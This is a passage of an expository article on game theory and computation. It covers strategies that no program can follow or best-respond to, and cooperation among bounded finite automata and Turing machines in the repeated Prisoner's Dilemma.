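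The contrarian, for example, ignores its actual opponent and always runs the same machine m on the same text, so it always plays the same action. If the domain contains only the Battle of the Sexes and this one opponent, a program that always plays the matching action is rational but m is not. We can build such a domain for any m. This resembles the choice between ProbeBot and TrapBot, where whoever runs the game has to decide which programs to admit.

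### A winning strategy that no program can follow

Computability also limits players who see only each other's moves. Michael Rabin gave an early example in 1957, which Tashiro (1997), in *Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria*, describes. The players know a computable function h and make three moves:

1. Player 1 picks a whole number x.
2. Player 2 sees x and picks a whole number y.
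3. Player 1 sees y and picks a whole number z. Player 1 wins if h(z) = x + y, and otherwise player 2 wins.

Let S be the set of values of h. Player 2 is certain to win if x + y lies outside S. Rabin chose h to leave infinitely many numbers outside S, so player 2 always has a winning y.

However, S is also a "simple" set, which means that no algorithm can list infinitely many numbers outside S without also listing some number in S. If a program could find a winning y for every x, we could run it on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and list x + y each time. Every number on the list would lie outside S, and the list would contain infinitely many numbers because x + y is at least x. This is impossible, so no program can follow a winning strategy.

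If player 1 can read player 2's program and that program always answers, player 1 can find a way to beat it by trying all pairs of x and z until h(z) equals x plus the program's reply to x. The search succeeds because the program must make a mistake for some x.

Tashiro adds a game with only two moves, in which both players want low scores. Player 1 picks a number x, which also identifies a program. Player 2 then picks y and scores x if y encodes a complete run of program x on input x, and x + y + 1 otherwise. The best reply is a y that encodes such a run if one exists, and 0 if not, so a program that always found the best reply would solve the halting problem. A referee can still calculate every score, because checking whether y encodes a complete run takes finite time.

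### A computable strategy with no computable best response

The same difficulty arises in an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players care about their long-run average payoff. In *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games* (2020), Dargaj and Simonsen credit Vicki Knoblauch with the first proof, from 1994. They also give a construction in which the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

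Applied to our payoffs, their construction gives player 2 a program that we can call ExaminerBot. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests, and the test in round 2^t asks what program t outputs on input t. Player 1 answers with a move: cooperating means "0", and defecting means "something other than 0". ExaminerBot chooses its move in round r as follows:

1. Run every program t whose test is already over on input t, for r steps each.
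2. If any of these programs has finished and its output contradicts player 1's answer, defect.
3. If player 1 has defected in an earlier round that was not a test, defect.
4. Otherwise, cooperate.

ExaminerBot always answers, because each round involves finitely many programs and steps. Once it has a reason to defect, it defects in every later round.

If player 1 passes every test and cooperates in all other rounds, it averages 3, because tests are too rare (19 in the first million rounds) to affect the long-run average. No strategy averages more than 3, so this strategy is a best response. If player 1 gives a wrong answer about a program that halts, ExaminerBot eventually discovers the mistake and defects forever, so player 1 averages at most 1. When a program never halts, either answer passes.

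But no computable strategy can pass every test. Suppose player 1 uses a program s, and write a program g that does the following on input n:

1. Simulate the match between s and ExaminerBot up to round 2^n.
2. If s cooperates in that round, output 1. If s defects, output 0.

Like every program, g has a number in the list, say k. In round 2^k, s must predict whether g outputs 0 on input k. If s answers "0", g outputs 1, and if s answers "something other than 0", g outputs 0. So s fails this test and averages at most 1.

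The tests use questions about outputs because Player 1 could easily evade a question about halting by always answering "it halts", which no finite amount of waiting could prove wrong.

Access to ExaminerBot's source code wouldn't help player 1. The proof covers every program s, including those that already contain ExaminerBot's text.

The two players can even be in equilibrium if player 1 passes every test, cooperates in all other rounds and defects forever if player 2 ever defects. Both players then average 3, and neither can do better by switching strategies. No program can carry out player 1's strategy, though player 2's is an ordinary program.

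The size of the loss depends on how players value the future. If they discount later rounds, a program can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff by storing the right moves for the first n rounds, with n large enough, since later mistakes reduce the payoff only slightly. It may still be impossible for a program to play an exact best response. Nachbar and Zame prove this in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* for a class of discounted games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma.

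### Which games have such strategies

Dargaj and Simonsen determine exactly which repeated two-player games have a computable strategy with no computable best response when payoffs are long-run averages. They call a game trivial for player 1 if, whatever player 2 does, player 1 has a reply that earns the highest payoff in the table. Rock-paper-scissors is an example, because every move loses to some other move. In such a game, player 1 can run player 2's program on the moves so far to predict its next move, then play the best reply. Player 1 therefore has a computable best response to every computable strategy.

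In every other game where player 1 has at least two actions, player 2 has a computable strategy that has best responses, but none of them are computable. The paper's general proof needs a small correction for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because its definitions make "defect" the right answer to both kinds of test. ExaminerBot avoids this problem by using two different moves, as the paper's construction for equilibria does.

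These games also have computable strategies with no best response of any kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose player 2 defects until player 1 first defects, in round t. After that, player 2 defects in every round that is a multiple of t + 1 and cooperates in the others. Player 1 can then average (4t + 1)/(t + 1) by continuing to defect, which is 2.5 for t = 1 and 3.7 for t = 9. Player 1 can always get a higher average by waiting one more round before first defecting, but gets 0 by waiting forever.

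The condition is stricter if the two strategies must also be in equilibrium. Player 1 then needs at least two actions, and the repeated game must have an equilibrium in which player 1's average payoff exceeds the punishment level, the lowest average to which player 2 can hold player 1. The Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies because mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and the punishment level is 1, but Deadlock, in which both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, does not. An algorithm can check the condition quickly from the payoff table.

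### Automata that cannot count to the last round

Rubinstein doubts that these impossibility results are a good reason to study players with limited rationality. He thinks the more interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on a machine's time, size and ability to observe. Much of the work on such limits uses finite automata.

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, each with an action. After each round, its current state and the opponent's move determine its next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The automaton doesn't see its opponent's code, and it remembers past moves only through its current state.

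The problem that ExaminerBot creates does not arise with finite automata. Nachbar and Zame note that every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton, although finding it may take a more powerful machine. In the infinitely repeated game with discounting, the best response needs no more states than the opponent has, because it can track the opponent's state.

Limiting the number of states in the players' automata can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. Without such a limit, both players defect in every round of every equilibrium. In a four-round game, two tit-for-tat players earn 12 each, but one of them could earn 13 by cooperating three times and defecting in the last round. No other change earns more than 12. Defecting in the last two rounds, for example, earns 3 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 11.

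Now suppose automata may have at most three states. To defect for the first time in round 4 against an opponent that has always cooperated, an automaton needs a different state for each round. If it returned to an earlier state before round 4, it would repeat the same cycle of cooperating states forever. The deviation therefore takes four states, more than the limit allows, so two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. The same argument works for n rounds and any limit from 2 to n − 1 states. The lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* from the University of Illinois also include this case.

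This limit is severe by the standards of real computers. An automaton needs 1,000 states to count 1,000 rounds, but a computer can store the count in ten bits.

### Keeping a larger automaton busy

Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation can survive with much larger automata. He later restated the theorem in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. For any whole number k, suppose the game has T rounds and each player's limit on states lies between the k-th root of T and T^k. If T is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which the players choose their automata at random and both average within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. The automata may therefore have many more states than the game has rounds.

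The players sustain cooperation by making each other's automata use their states for something else. Rubinstein explains the idea with a simpler game, in which each player decides in every round whether to continue or stop. If both continue, each earns 3 for that round. If only one stops, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both stop, each gets 1. The game ends as soon as anyone stops, or after round T.

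At first, the only input to the automata in this game is a signal that another round has begun. If they have fewer than T states, they can't count to the last round, so one equilibrium is for both to continue to the end. If they have T states or more, the only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to stop immediately.

Now let each automaton also send messages. Each player draws a message at random, and each automaton must keep repeating the message it receives or the opponent will stop the game. Each automaton therefore needs a separate state for every possible message. Suppose there are ten rounds, 1,000 messages and just enough states to handle them all.

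A player could gain 2 by stopping alone in round 10. To do this after one particular message, its automaton must count the rounds while still repeating that message, which by Rubinstein's count uses up the states for nine other messages. The player therefore gains 2 with probability 1/1,000, but with probability 9/1,000 it fails to repeat the message, the game ends early, and it loses much more than 2.

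Neyman's automata encode messages as moves because they have no separate channel for them. Ten rounds of cooperating or defecting can encode 1,024 different messages. After a short opening of these moves, the players cooperate for nearly all of the remaining rounds, but they defect if the opening goes wrong.

Cooperation disappears if the automata are large enough. Neyman points out that if the size limits grow exponentially with the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as without any limit, because an automaton can have a separate state for every possible history. Below that size, the result extends beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, the equilibrium payoffs in two-player games approach the full set of feasible and individually rational payoffs as the number of rounds increases, provided that at least one player's limit grows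 more slowly than exponentially and neither limit is too small.

*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that this kind of cooperation is fragile. It relies on a pattern so complicated that following it takes all of a machine's capacity, and the pattern breaks down if noise alters some moves. Rubinstein also doubts that the need to remember messages explains why people cooperate in such games. He expects people would not stop immediately even in a short game they had plenty of time to analyse.

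### A cost for every state

Penalizing players for each state in their automaton has a different effect from limiting the number of states. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies infinitely many rounds and assumes that players care first about their average payoff and, between automata that earn the same average, prefer the one with fewer states. Even this weak preference for simplicity makes mutual cooperation hard to sustain.

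Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other, so neither ever uses its defecting state, even though the threat of defection sustains their cooperation. Each player has a reason to drop that state, since a simpler automaton would earn the same payoff. But an automaton without a defecting state always cooperates, so the opponent can exploit it.

In his 1998 book, Rubinstein describes a two-state automaton that uses its threat once at the start:

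- In its first state, it defects. It moves to the second state when the opponent also defects.
- In its second state, it cooperates. It returns to the first state if the opponent defects.

Two copies are in equilibrium. They defect in round 1 and cooperate from then on. A player who later defects earns 4 and then at most 1 before cooperation resumes, for a total of 5 over two rounds instead of 6. Both states are needed, because a player who always cooperates never moves the opponent out of its first state and earns 0, while one who always defects alternates between 1 and 4, averaging 2.5.

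The 1986 paper rules this out by letting players change their automata during the game. After round 1, neither copy needs its defecting state again, so both players would drop it. In Rubinstein's solution, every state must be used repeatedly, so no automaton can keep an unused state for punishing the other player.

This also means that if one player changes its move, the other must change too. Otherwise, the second player would be using different states for the same move just to count rounds, and could drop one of them by watching for the first player's change. In the long run, the players' moves therefore either always match or always differ.

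If the moves match, any punishment for a defector must be part of the regular cycle of cooperation and defection. Rubinstein proves that if this cycle includes any mutual cooperation, a player can always gain from some plan of defection. This leaves only constant defection, which gives each player a payoff of 1.

If the moves differ, the players take turns exploiting each other. If they alternate, each earns 4 and 0 in turn and averages 2. They can also divide the rounds unequally, as long as each averages more than 1. For example, if player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates in two of every three rounds, and they swap roles in the third, they average about 2.67 and 1.33. This arrangement needs no reserve punishment, because a player who doesn't receive the other's cooperation waits before cooperating in return.

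### Seeing plans and seeing only outcomes

Automata that are penalized for each state can behave differently depending on whether they see an opponent's plan or only what happens. Rubinstein shows this with another repeated game. In each round, player 1 either opts out or trusts player 2. If player 1 opts out, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 0. If player 1 trusts player 2, player 2 can share, so that player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1, or take, so that player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3.

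If each automaton sees the other's plan for the round, including what player 2 would have done if player 1 had not opted out, some equilibria include trust and sharing. If the automata see only what actually happened, player 1 always opts out:

1. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cost of states rules out most combinations of moves. If the players ever reach trust and sharing, the only other outcome that can occur is opting out.
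2. Player 2 then never takes, so a one-state automaton that always shares would do just as well and cost less.
3. Against that automaton, player 1 does best with one state that always trusts.
4. But player 2 would then switch to always taking, so the players are not in equilibrium.

Seeing a plan is closer to reading source code, but an automaton still receives only the current round's plan, not the whole program that produced it.

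### Turing machines with few states

Megiddo and Wigderson (1986), in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, combine the two approaches by modelling players as Turing machines with a limited number of internal states but unlimited time and tape. These machines can record the whole history of play and count the rounds, yet the results suggest that they can come close to full cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round.

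The only profitable deviation against a tit-for-tat player is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. To do this, a machine must count the rounds and have the number of the last one, which must come from its own rules if it starts with a blank tape. Only finitely many machines have a given number of states and tape symbols, and against an opponent that keeps cooperating, each defects for the first time in at most one particular round. If players are limited to these machines and none of them first defects in the last round of the game, none can carry out the profitable deviation, and two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium.
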